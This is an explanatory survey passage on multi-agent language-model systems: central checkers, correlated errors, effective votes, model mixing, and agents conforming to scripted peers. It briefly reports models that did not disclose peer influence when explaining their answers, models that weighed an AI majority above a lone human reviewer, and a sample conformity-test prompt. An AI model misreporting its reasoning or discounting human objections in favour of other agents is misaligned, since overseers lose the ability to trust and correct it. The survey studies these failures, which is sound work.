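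In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) replaced agents' answers with biased ones and counted how many later decisions changed. The agents predicted people's income, whether defendants would reoffend and whether patients would return to hospital. Decisions changed most in chains and rings, and least in fully connected and mesh networks. But a changed decision isn't necessarily wrong, and some models moved away from the inserted bias.

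In Xie and colleagues' tests, a meaningless codeword spread to almost every agent in fully connected groups, but in Chataigner and colleagues' tests, every agent had the full case and could judge it for itself.

### Why a central checker helps, and how it fails

A central checker can compare outputs that the other agents never see together. If one agent reports sales of 105,000 units and another reports warehouse stock that implies sales of 10,500, neither figure looks wrong on its own, but the checker can see that they conflict. The checker can also compare the results with the original task before anyone acts on them.

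In Banu's example of three agents, each with a 10% error rate, a checker that catches half of their errors reduces the chance of a bad result from 27.1% to 14.3%. This assumes that the checker never spoils good work. If it independently ruined 15% of results, by misreading the task or combining the parts wrongly, the chance of a bad result would return to about 27%. Comparing the agents' outputs also doesn't help if all three have made the same mistake.

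A checker that also hands out the work is a single point of failure, because its mistakes reach everyone. Huang and colleagues tested two programming systems and found that success was lower when the faulty agent directed the work than when it carried it out. In one system, success was 22.0% with a faulty product manager and 26.8% with a faulty engineer. In the other, it was 25.3% when the instructing agent was faulty and 29.3% when its assistant was. Chataigner and colleagues likewise found that a biased answer changed more decisions when it came from the centre of a star-shaped network than from its edge, which fits the gap between managing agents and workers in Xie and colleagues' tests.

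The kinds of failure also differ by topology. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) applied Cemri and colleagues' list of 14 failure types to runs grouped by arrangement. Centralised systems had a disproportionate share of failures in checking the result, while layered pipelines had more cases of agents withholding information or ignoring what they received. This pattern fits the way information moves in each design, though the tasks or software may explain part of it.

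A checker is safer if it can reach the original evidence without relying on the agent whose work it checks. Zhou and colleagues found that methods for recovering lost evidence worked as long as one route to it remained unaffected, but failed when the same fault reached every route. A checker also can't wait for a warning, because 76.2% of the failures caused by messages with missing parts showed no immediate sign that anything was wrong.

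### Choosing an arrangement for a task

An orchestrator is most clearly useful when agents can complete parts of a task separately. Banu gives the example of assessing a supplier, with separate agents for legal terms, security and cost. If each part takes eight minutes and coordination takes two, the team finishes in 10 minutes instead of 24. The orchestrator receives all three reports anyway, so it can compare them with little extra work.

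A single agent is better suited to work in which each step depends on the last. For example, if fixing a bug takes three steps of 100 tokens each, one agent uses 300 tokens. If a different agent does each step, the two handovers each add 45 tokens for writing the message and reconstructing missing context, which brings the total to 390. The handovers are worthwhile only if a new agent adds something, such as access to another system or a fresh check. These figures are illustrative, but PlanCraft shows the same problem in practice.

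For broad searches, such as web research, decentralised teams had a small advantage, perhaps because agents could follow different leads and share what they found. The evidence on tasks with many tools is less clear. Kim and colleagues found that the drawbacks of coordination grew with the number of tools, and suggest that dividing a fixed budget leaves each agent with too little to use the tools. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they accounted for results being similar within each set of tasks. On Workbench, which has 16 tools, decentralised teams still slightly outperformed single agents.

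A task's overall difficulty is a poor guide to how well a team will do on it. Kim and colleagues gave financial analysis a complexity score of 0.41 and PlanCraft 0.42, but teams did very well on the first and badly on the second. The score is also based partly on how much teams struggled with each task, so a developer can't fully calculate it before trying a team. It's more useful to ask whether one agent can finish its part without knowing another's result.

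The number of turns per task rises quickly as agents are added. Single agents averaged 7 turns, and Kim and colleagues' fitted curve gives about 69 for six agents and 157 for ten. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents and then fell.

### Teams with different models

Kim and colleagues also tested 13 mixed-model teams on web research. Centralised mixed teams scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points above, which the researchers mostly attribute to the stronger model in each team.

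Teams scored slightly higher when the stronger model did the delegated work than when it was the orchestrator. A team of GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano, for example, scored 21% with GPT-5 doing the delegated work and 19% with GPT-5 as the orchestrator. A similar team of Claude models scored 42% and 37%. The paper gives two different scores, 43% and 32%, for a team made up only of the stronger Claude model, so it is unclear whether the mixed Claude teams did better or worse than that team.

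These teams mostly combined a strong and a weak model from the same company, so the losses may simply reflect the weaker model's lower ability. In the only team that combined models from different companies, Gemini 2.5 Pro directed GPT-5, and the team scored 17%. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether equally capable models with different weaknesses would catch one another's mistakes.

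## How often language models make the same mistakes

A second model can only catch a mistake that it doesn't make itself. In the earlier invoice calculation, five agents that were each wrong 20% of the time reached a wrong majority only 5.8% of the time, assuming their errors were independent. If the agents share even one blind spot, the majority will be wrong much more often.

### What a shared failure does to a vote

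Suppose the agents' base model always misreads one type of invoice, which makes up 10% of the total, so all five agents get these wrong. On the other 90%, each agent errs independently one time in nine, so each is still wrong 20% of the time overall. Testing any one agent would show the same error rate as before.

The majority is now wrong on all of the first 10%. On the rest, three or more agents are wrong about 1.2% of the time, which adds roughly one percentage point. The vote is therefore wrong about 11% of the time, almost twice the rate for independent agents. Adding more agents can remove only that one percentage point, so the error rate can't fall below 10%.

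Unanimous agreement loses even more of its value. If errors are independent and each agent can only approve or reject, a unanimous verdict is wrong about 0.1% of the time. With the shared blind spot, it is wrong about 17% of the time, which is hardly better than asking one agent.

Researchers usually measure this overlap with the correlation ρ between two agents' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the agents are always wrong on the same inputs. For two agents that are each wrong with probability p,

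ρ = (P(both wrong) − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

In the example, both agents are wrong on 11.1% of invoices (10% plus 90% × (1/9)²), compared with 4% for independent agents. The correlation is therefore (0.111 − 0.04)/0.16, or 0.44.

A further formula converts the correlation into a number of independent votes. Averaging n independent judgements divides the variance of their error by n. If the judgements are correlated, it divides the variance by only

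n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

so this is the number of independent votes they are worth. Five agents with a correlation of 0.44 are worth 1.8 votes. However many agents join, the figure can't rise above 1/ρ, or 2.25.

Even without a complete blind spot, voting can have a minimum error rate if models tend to err on the same inputs. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives this minimum. By its formula, if agents are each wrong 20% of the time and their underlying tendencies to err have a correlation of 0.5, no number of votes can bring the error rate below about 12%.

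### Earlier work on shared failures

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago, when some proposed running several separately written versions of a program and taking a vote. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested 27 versions of one program, written separately at two universities. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, because different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult cases.

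*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies competing organisations that use the same algorithm, for example to rank job applicants. According to the summary of its result in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026), a shared algorithm may look like the best choice to each organisation, but the correlated failures can leave society worse off than if each had used a less accurate method of its own.

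### How often wrong answers match

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied how often language models make the same mistakes, using two public leaderboards that record models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, supplied 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM supplied 71 models' answers to 14,042. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

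When two models both answered a HELM question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. People taking an exam in separate rooms would also choose the same wrong answers more often than chance.

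The error correlation described above depends on whether models fail on the same questions, while this measure is how often they choose the same wrong answer when they fail. Both affect a majority vote, because a wrong answer is more likely to win when more models choose it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often failed to pick it.

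Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models' errors matched more often when the models came from the same company or had the same architecture. Errors also matched more often between more accurate models, even when they shared neither company nor architecture. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

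They also had 20 models rate résumés and simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly selected language model, about 20% got no interviews. Not all of this increase is harmful, because every firm was hiring for the same job, so an unsuitable applicant should do badly everywhere.

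Accurate models agree more often because they are both right more often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this with a similarity measure called CAPA. It has the same formula as the kappa that Cemri and colleagues used for their annotators, but it calculates expected agreement for two independent models with the same accuracies as the real ones and wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options. For example, suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong option on 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. The full version also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

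Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. On both sets of questions, models in the more accurate bands were more similar to each other. If this trend continues, agents will make fewer mistakes, but other agents will miss a larger share of those that remain.

Part of the trend may come from faulty answer keys. When a key is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and those answers all match. Such cases would make up a larger share of a strong model's recorded errors, since it has few of them. HELM's questions came from MMLU, a widely used collection covering dozens of subjects. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used a version of MMLU in which people had rechecked 3,000 questions to fix errors.

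Similar mistakes also weaken one model's checks on another, because a model is less likely to catch an error it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B judged the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B 67% of the time, although Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version (51% compared with 41%).

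### How many votes a panel is worth

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much a panel of models gains from its size. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had given it.

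The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. A panel of models with the same error rates but independent errors would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.46.

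Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some answers counted as errors may be reasonable readings that most people didn't share. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent votes.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) is the most recent broad test and covers 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The table compares some of its results with Kohli's and with those of two forecasting studies, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). The effective votes are calculated with the formula above.

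| Task | Models | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting, simulated market | 10 agents on one model | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Forecasting, public questions | 3 models from 3 companies | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Judging sentence pairs | 9 models from 7 developers | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 67 models from 21 developers | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| Competitive programming | 18 models | 0.27 | 3.2 |
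| Graduate-level science | 52 models | 0.25 | 3.8 |

Spiro's correlation is the highest in the table, but it partly reflects how the study defined an error. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events, and subtracted the actual outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) from each forecast. When an event is hard to predict, the outcome surprises every forecaster equally. Suppose two forecasters predict coin tosses, and each independently names probabilities that vary randomly around 50% with a standard deviation of 15 points. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.92. We therefore can't tell from Spiro's figure how much of the error comes from shared bias.

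Effective votes are also only a rough guide, because correlations between pairs don't determine how often a whole group fails. For example, three models might each be wrong on two questions out of four. If all three miss the first question and each misses a different one of the others, the majority is wrong on one question. If all three get the first question right and a different pair of models misses each of the others, the majority is wrong on three. The error correlation between any two models is zero in both cases.

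Chen therefore recommends measuring how often every model is wrong at once. No vote or other method that picks one of the models' answers can succeed on those questions. All 67 models were wrong on 5.2% of the mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between all pairs of models predicted 2.3%. The measured rate is imprecise because every model was wrong on only 17 problems.

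How often models all fail together also depends heavily on the format of the questions. Chen gave models the same 79 science questions twice, first with multiple-choice options and then without. Without options, there were ten questions that every model missed, compared with none when options were given. A model that doesn't know the answer can still guess correctly from a list of options, so in a large group at least one model is usually right. Agents at work rarely have such a list, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often they would all fail together.

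### Why separately trained models fail alike

Leading models learn from much of the same public text. If a false belief is common on the internet, or a subject is barely covered there, separately trained models can share the same error or gap.

The models may have learned some of these errors from human writing. Spiro compared the models' forecasts with those of people on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. People overestimated the chance of events most in the same subject areas as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87. The human forecasts were made before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, so people couldn't have picked up the pattern from it. But the comparison covers only five subject areas, and the correlation narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

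Spiro also looked for influence in the other direction, from models to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch. People's forecasts moved somewhat towards the models'. However, both were moving towards the eventual outcome, and after Spiro accounted for this, no clear influence from the models remained. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, so it can't rule one out. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had less reason to copy them.

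Later training seems to make models more alike. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on examples of following instructions. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among models with this extra training. The CAPA between the basic versions of Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which come from different developers, was 0.04, and between the instruction-trained versions it was 0.17. Similar instruction data is a likely reason, though the researchers did not test this directly.

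Architecture appears to matter less than training data. Almost all leading models use a design called the transformer. Falcon's developer also made a model with a different design, called Mamba, and its mistakes resembled those of Falcon's transformer more than those of Llama. This evidence comes from only a few small models.

### Shared blind spots or hard questions

Models might also fail together because some questions are harder than others. Suppose several agents handle the same invoices, half of them easy and half hard. Each agent is wrong on 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, or 20% overall, and their errors are otherwise independent.

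Two such agents are both wrong on 0.25% of the easy invoices and 12.25% of the hard ones, an average of 6.25%. Independent agents would both be wrong 4% of the time, so the error correlation is (0.0625 − 0.04)/0.16, or 0.14. The correlation is zero within each group of invoices, but someone who knew only the agents' accuracy would conclude that they shared some flaw.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, make this objection to the studies by Goel and colleagues and by Kim, Garg and colleagues. The objection carries extra weight because Garg worked on the second of those studies and Raghavan helped introduce the idea of algorithmic monoculture. They reanalysed the leaderboard data with a method from exam design, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on both the model's ability and the question's difficulty. On HELM, this method removed most of the excess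 agreement, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

But nobody had labelled the questions as easy or hard. The method infers difficulty from how many models get a question wrong, so it can misclassify a shared blind spot as a difficult question. In the opening example, every agent misread the same 10% of invoices. The method would rate those invoices as extremely hard and find no shared flaw.

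Jo and colleagues demonstrated this problem by analysing only OpenAI's models. Almost all the excess agreement disappeared, although these models probably share much of their training. It reappeared as they added other companies' models, which got some of the supposedly hard questions right. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. An analyst therefore has to decide beforehand which causes of agreement to treat as normal, then check whether the result changes under other reasonable choices.

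Jo and colleagues conclude that HELM's data can't show whether its models form a monoculture. From the Hugging Face data, they conclude that some monoculture exists, because the models fell into two groups that reflected who had made them more than how accurate they were or which subjects they were good at.

Kohli avoided the circularity by measuring difficulty without the models, using the amount of disagreement among the 100 people who judged each pair of sentences. Difficulty measured this way explained about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent models would have achieved. With a finer division by difficulty, it explained between 13% and 34%, depending on the dataset. Different pairs may be hard for models than for people, but difficulty for people doesn't explain most of the gap.

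Errors do the same damage to an organisation that relies on a vote, whatever their cause. With the easy and hard invoices, a majority of five is wrong 11.8% of the time, slightly more often than with the shared blind spot (11.0%). But by the formula, the five agents are worth 3.2 votes in the first case and only 1.8 in the second, which is another reason not to rely on the formula alone.

The remedy depends on the cause. Adding agents would help with the hard invoices, because each agent is still right more often than not, so the majority's error rate would gradually fall towards zero. It would do almost nothing about the blind spot, but using a different model might help.

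### When mixing models helps

A second model is most useful if it is about as accurate as the first and fails on different inputs. In practice, an organisation may have to give up some of one to get the other. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept a false claim:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

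Suppose an agent wrongly approves 10% of bad invoices. If its checker has the same error rate and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will approve 4.2% of bad invoices. A checker from another model family might have a correlation of only 0.26, which would reduce this to 3.3%. But if the new checker wrongly approves 20% of bad invoices, both will approve 5.1%, which is more than with the first checker.

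Gorbett and colleagues measured these two correlations for pairs of models within the same family and across families. They tested 15 open models on sets of true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, switching to a different family reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing models from different families is therefore weak protection by itself. In Kohli's panel, the two models in each of the three pairs with the most similar errors came from different developers, and keeping only the best model from each developer left fewer effective votes (1.9).

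Adding weaker models to a group can make its combined answers worse. The clearest evidence comes from work on Mixture-of-Agents, a method in which several models answer a request and another model combines their answers. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) reported that a mix of open models beat GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4 compares models' answers with reference answers. Li, Lin and colleagues then replaced the six different models with six answers from the strongest of them, and the score rose from 59.1% to 65.7%.

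The mixed group was at a disadvantage because it included models that scored as low as 25% alone, compared with 53% for the strongest. Li, Lin and colleagues also compared their method with a version of the mixed group that combined answers only once. A version with an extra round, reported in the original paper, had scored 65.1%, almost as much as combining six answers from the best model. The single-model method reached that score with less computation, but the paper doesn't show that mixing models is always worse.

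Li, Lin and colleagues tested more than 70 combinations of models and settings and found that accuracy and variety both improved the results, but accuracy mattered more. When they added a second model's answers to 30 answers from Qwen2-7B, a Llama model of about the same accuracy raised the score by about two percentage points, while a model five points less accurate lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

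Chen found similar results with newer models. Across all groups of three from a pool of 15 models, a majority vote scored on average about 10 percentage points below the group's best member on harder questions and 2 points below on easier ones. When Chen used only models of similar accuracy, three answers from different models scored an average of 2.7 points higher than three from the best model. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated answers from one model.

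Choosing models specifically for variety may work slightly better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared the most varied groups of models with other groups of similar ability. The varied groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks and more correct ones on nine. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of difficult questions, they gave 9.0 wrong answers per 100 instead of 9.9. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 but 1.2 fewer correct ones, because they more often failed to reach a majority. That tradeoff is worthwhile if a person can take over the undecided cases.

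### The costs and limits of variety

A system that mixes models is harder to maintain than one built on a single model, and Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* says variety may make individual agents less consistent or the system less efficient. The same money might also buy one better model. On Colombian law, the best model scored six percentage points higher than the vote of 15 models. But an organisation can identify the best model only if it has reliable answers to test against. Without them, mixing models offers some protection against choosing a poor one.

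*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) found that giving copies of one model different instructions, a cheaper way to get variety than using different models, didn't help on competition mathematics. Some copies were told to start with small cases and others to work backwards.

Cohen and colleagues explain mathematically when training several models separately would help. They consider models that learn from the same examples to sort inputs into two classes, and ask how often all of the models are wrong on the same input. When a mistake comes from random choices during training, another model trained on the same data can get the input right, and under certain conditions the chance that every model fails shrinks exponentially with the number of models.

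Other shared mistakes come from gaps in the training data. Suppose a lender trains several models on the same 1,000 past applicants, and a certain kind of creditworthy applicant makes up one in 1,000 of the population. There is a 37% chance that the data contain no such person. In that case, all the models may reject every applicant of this kind, however many the lender trains. With 5,000 past applicants the chance falls to 0.7%, and with 7,000 to 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that for some problems this extra data is necessary. Their theorem covers the worst case for simple classifiers, so it can't be used to estimate how often language models fail for this reason, but it does explain why a second model trained on the same text might not help.

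A check that uses other information avoids this limit. For example, an agent can look up the relevant law instead of relying on what its model learned in training. Gradient Institute recommends combining language models with human review and rule-based checks.

Organisations can also find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", and asked about each claim separately. If two models accept both claims, they must share at least one error. In tests, the researchers used this method to prove that at least 11% of the claims two models both accepted were false, when the actual share was up to 37%. The method can't detect cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

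## How readily an agent gives way to its peers

Errors that start out independent may become correlated once agents can read one another's answers. If the agents conform, the group loses the disagreement that would have exposed a mistake.

Researchers measure how readily an agent gives way to its peers with a test borrowed from psychology. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch sat one volunteer among actors and had each person say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The task was easy, but in some rounds all the actors gave the same wrong answer before the volunteer's turn. Volunteers went along with them about 32% of the time, but about 5.5% of the time when one actor gave the right answer, according to figures cited in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026).

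In the version for language models, a researcher first asks an agent each question alone and keeps the questions it gets right. The researcher then asks those questions again in a fresh conversation, this time listing answers from invented peers who all chose the same wrong option. The conformity rate is the share of questions on which the agent switches to the peers' answer. One of the prompts used by Soffer and colleagues, shortened and reworded, looks like this:

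> A student predicts that plants will grow faster if they get more hours of light. What kind of claim is this?
>
> A: conclusion. B: hypothesis. C: theory. D: statement.
>
> Answers so far, from seven participants: C, C, C, C, C, C, C.
>
> Reply with one letter.

Scripted peers put every model under the same pressure, but they can't explain or revise their answers as real agents might.

### When switching makes sense

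An agent can be right to switch to its peers' answer. Suppose an agent and its peers are each right on 70% of questions with four options, their errors are independent, and they choose each wrong option equally often. A peer then picks the right option 70% of the time and any particular wrong one 10% of the time, so each vote for an option multiplies its odds of being right by seven. If the agent chooses B and one peer chooses C, the votes cancel out. If two peers choose C, it is seven times as likely to be right as B. If seven peers choose C, it is more than 100,000 times as likely (7⁶), and an agent with no other evidence should switch.

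But if the seven peers are copies of one model that always agree, their votes count as one, and B and C are equally likely. An agent that can work out the answer itself also has better evidence than a vote count. The test prompt doesn't specify how accurate the peers are or whether they are independent, so we can't tell from a switch alone whether the agent weighed the evidence badly.

Some of the answers that agents change after seeing their peers' choices would have changed anyway. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran five copies of GPT-4o on questions they had disagreed on. When the copies saw one another's choices, 47% of answers changed, but more than half of those also changed when an agent reconsidered alone. Of the answers that agents kept when reconsidering alone, 29% switched to a peer's answer when the agents saw their peers' choices. These switches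 went from right to wrong in 31% of cases, from wrong to right in 36%, and from one wrong answer to another in the rest.

The peers may also matter less than the text attributed to them. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested six small open models by inserting a wrong answer six times without attributing it to anyone. The models gave up 66.5% of their right answers, compared with 10.3% when they were only asked to double-check. Attributing the statements to numbered people lowered the figure to 57.4%, and attributing them to a panel of experts raised it to 79.4%. The inserted answer was usually the model's own second choice, but a randomly chosen wrong answer still had a large effect (60.7%).

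A test also needs peers who are right. In Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5% of its right answers when six peers were wrong, but corrected 98.2% of its wrong answers when the peers were right. Google's Gemma-2-9B gave up only 18.4% of its right answers and corrected only 5.0% of its wrong ones. A test with only wrong peers would make Gemma look like a much better judge than Qwen, but Gemma mostly kept its first answer whether its peers were right or wrong.

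### The first studies

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, ran an early version of the test on small models from four families. All of them conformed to some extent, on questions of both fact and opinion. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell when its peers agreed on a wrong answer but hardly changed when they gave a random mix of wrong answers, so the drop was due to the peers' agreement. Models were also more likely to switch answers when they had given their original answer a low probability.

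Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built a larger benchmark, BenchForm, with 3,299 multiple-choice questions on logic and language. They tested 11 models, each answering after six scripted peers. The simplest arrangements had a single round in which the peers were either all right or all wrong.

Two longer setups gave the peers a track record. In the "trust" version, the peers were right in earlier rounds and then all gave a wrong answer. In the "doubt" version, they were wrong in earlier rounds and then all gave the right answer. Nobody told the agent which earlier answers had been correct. The table shows how often an answer that was right when the agent worked alone became wrong.

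| Model | Wrong peers, one round | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 95.3% | 79.4% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |

Weng and colleagues call all three columns conformity rates, but the last measures something closer to the opposite. It shows how often, in the doubt version, an agent that could answer correctly alone chose a different answer even though its peers gave the correct one. Qwen2 7B did relatively well here, probably because it followed its peers almost everywhere, including when they were right.

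Larger models were generally steadier. Qwen2 7B kept 19.6% of its right answers in both longer versions, while Qwen2 72B kept 57.6%. A single dissenting peer didn't always help, and in the trust version it raised Qwen2 72B's error rate from about 30% to about 40%.

The researchers also asked two models to explain answers on which they had conformed. Llama 3 70B acknowledged its peers' influence in 160 of 254 cases, but Qwen2 72B did so in only 7 of 260. Developers therefore can't rely on an agent's explanation to detect conformity.

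### Who the peers are

Soffer and colleagues tested whether it matters who gives the wrong answer. They used 12 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The nine tasks were a text version of Asch's line-comparison test, four sets of factual questions and four sets of multi-step deduction problems. Seven peers gave the same wrong answer, without reasons.

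With unlabelled peers, the average conformity rate was 13.3%. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, raised this average with its rate of 40.8%, while no other model exceeded 16.9%. The average for the other eleven works out at about 10.8%.

The researchers then told each model that it belonged to a group, and labelled each peer as a member of that group or a different one. They divided the groups in three ways: arbitrarily into Blue and Green, into AI assistants and humans, and into the model's own family and GPT models.

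| Type of group | Wrong peers from the model's own group | Wrong peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue or Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The colours are the most revealing case because they contain no information about who is right, so an agent that weighed only evidence would ignore them. Soffer and colleagues tested only wrong majorities, so the lower rates of conformity to outsiders don't show better judgement. The models may have discounted outsiders whether or not they were right.

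The average increase for a model's own group was 3.5 percentage points, but this estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 6.3 points. Leaving out Llama-3.2-3B, which conformed less under every label, raises the estimate to about 4.3 points. The drop for human peers was small and could be due to chance.

In another set of tests, one of the seven peers gave the right answer. This ally made little difference if it came from the same group as the majority. But when the majority came from the model's own group and the ally from the other, conformity to the wrong answer rose to 21.4%, perhaps because the ally's different label drew attention to the division between groups.

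Models also sided with a wrong AI majority more often when the only human gave the right answer (20.0% of the time) than when nobody dissented (17.4%). The difference is barely statistically significant, but it could matter if an agent has to weigh a human reviewer's objection against approval from several other agents.

Claims of trustworthiness had larger effects. Conformity rose to 23.5% when the prompt described both the model and the wrong majority as safety-certified, and to 35.8% when an uncertified ally gave the right answer. The certification was a line of text that any agent could add to its own messages.

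People show some of the same tendencies. Soffer and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues in which people conformed 58% of the time with their own group and 8% with another, against a baseline of 32%. Being in the same group as their peers raised the models' conformity much less. Allies also helped Asch's volunteers far more than they helped the models, whose average conformity was almost unchanged, at 14.1%, with one unlabelled ally. Models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less, but smaller ones mostly kept following the wrong answer until almost half the peers opposed it.

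These comparisons with people are loose. A person can see at a glance which lines match, but models with up to 4 billion parameters, working alone, got a text version of the task right only 48% of the time, so some of the right answers they later abandoned were probably lucky guesses.

Asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering cut the baseline from 13.3% to 6.7%. It also removed most of the group effects, with rates of 8.1% for the model's own group and 5.6% for the other, though small differences between Blue and Green remained. An ally from the model's own group now reduced conformity with a wrong majority of outsiders to 3.9%.

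### The newest models

Leading commercial models have been tested much less. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six of them in October 2026, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the blank in ten sentences 100 times, for example by describing a plain-looking soup as surprisingly "delicious". The researchers then gave each model a choice of words, both alone and alongside invented participants who all preferred the word it had chosen less often.

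When ten participants chose a word that the model had often written itself, the share of its answers that matched theirs rose by an average of 49 percentage points. The share rose by 30 points for close synonyms that the model had never written, and did not rise for words with a very different meaning. Alone, GPT-6 Sol always chose "dread" over "anxiety" to describe a student's feeling about an exam. After five participants chose "anxiety", it chose "anxiety" 96% of the time. It never called the soup "disgusting", however many participants did.

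Following others is reasonable when either word would do, so the experiment doesn't show that these models would abandon a fact. The tests with factual questions used open models or older commercial ones such as GPT-4o, so the rates they found may not apply to these models. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that several small, plausible steps might move a leading model further than one large step, but didn't test this.

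### Why agents give way

Uncertainty is the best-supported explanation for why agents give way to their peers. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. When four peers gave wrong answers, the models abandoned 22.8% of their right answers on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. They abandoned 54.8% on a set of hard science questions and 71.0% on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts without offering answer options.

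Across MMLU's 57 subjects, conformity fell as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.92. A model's size made no clear difference. Lucky guesses explain only part of the switching. Among answers that a model had kept after one peer disagreed, four peers still reversed 14.7% on MMLU and 34.4% on the science questions.

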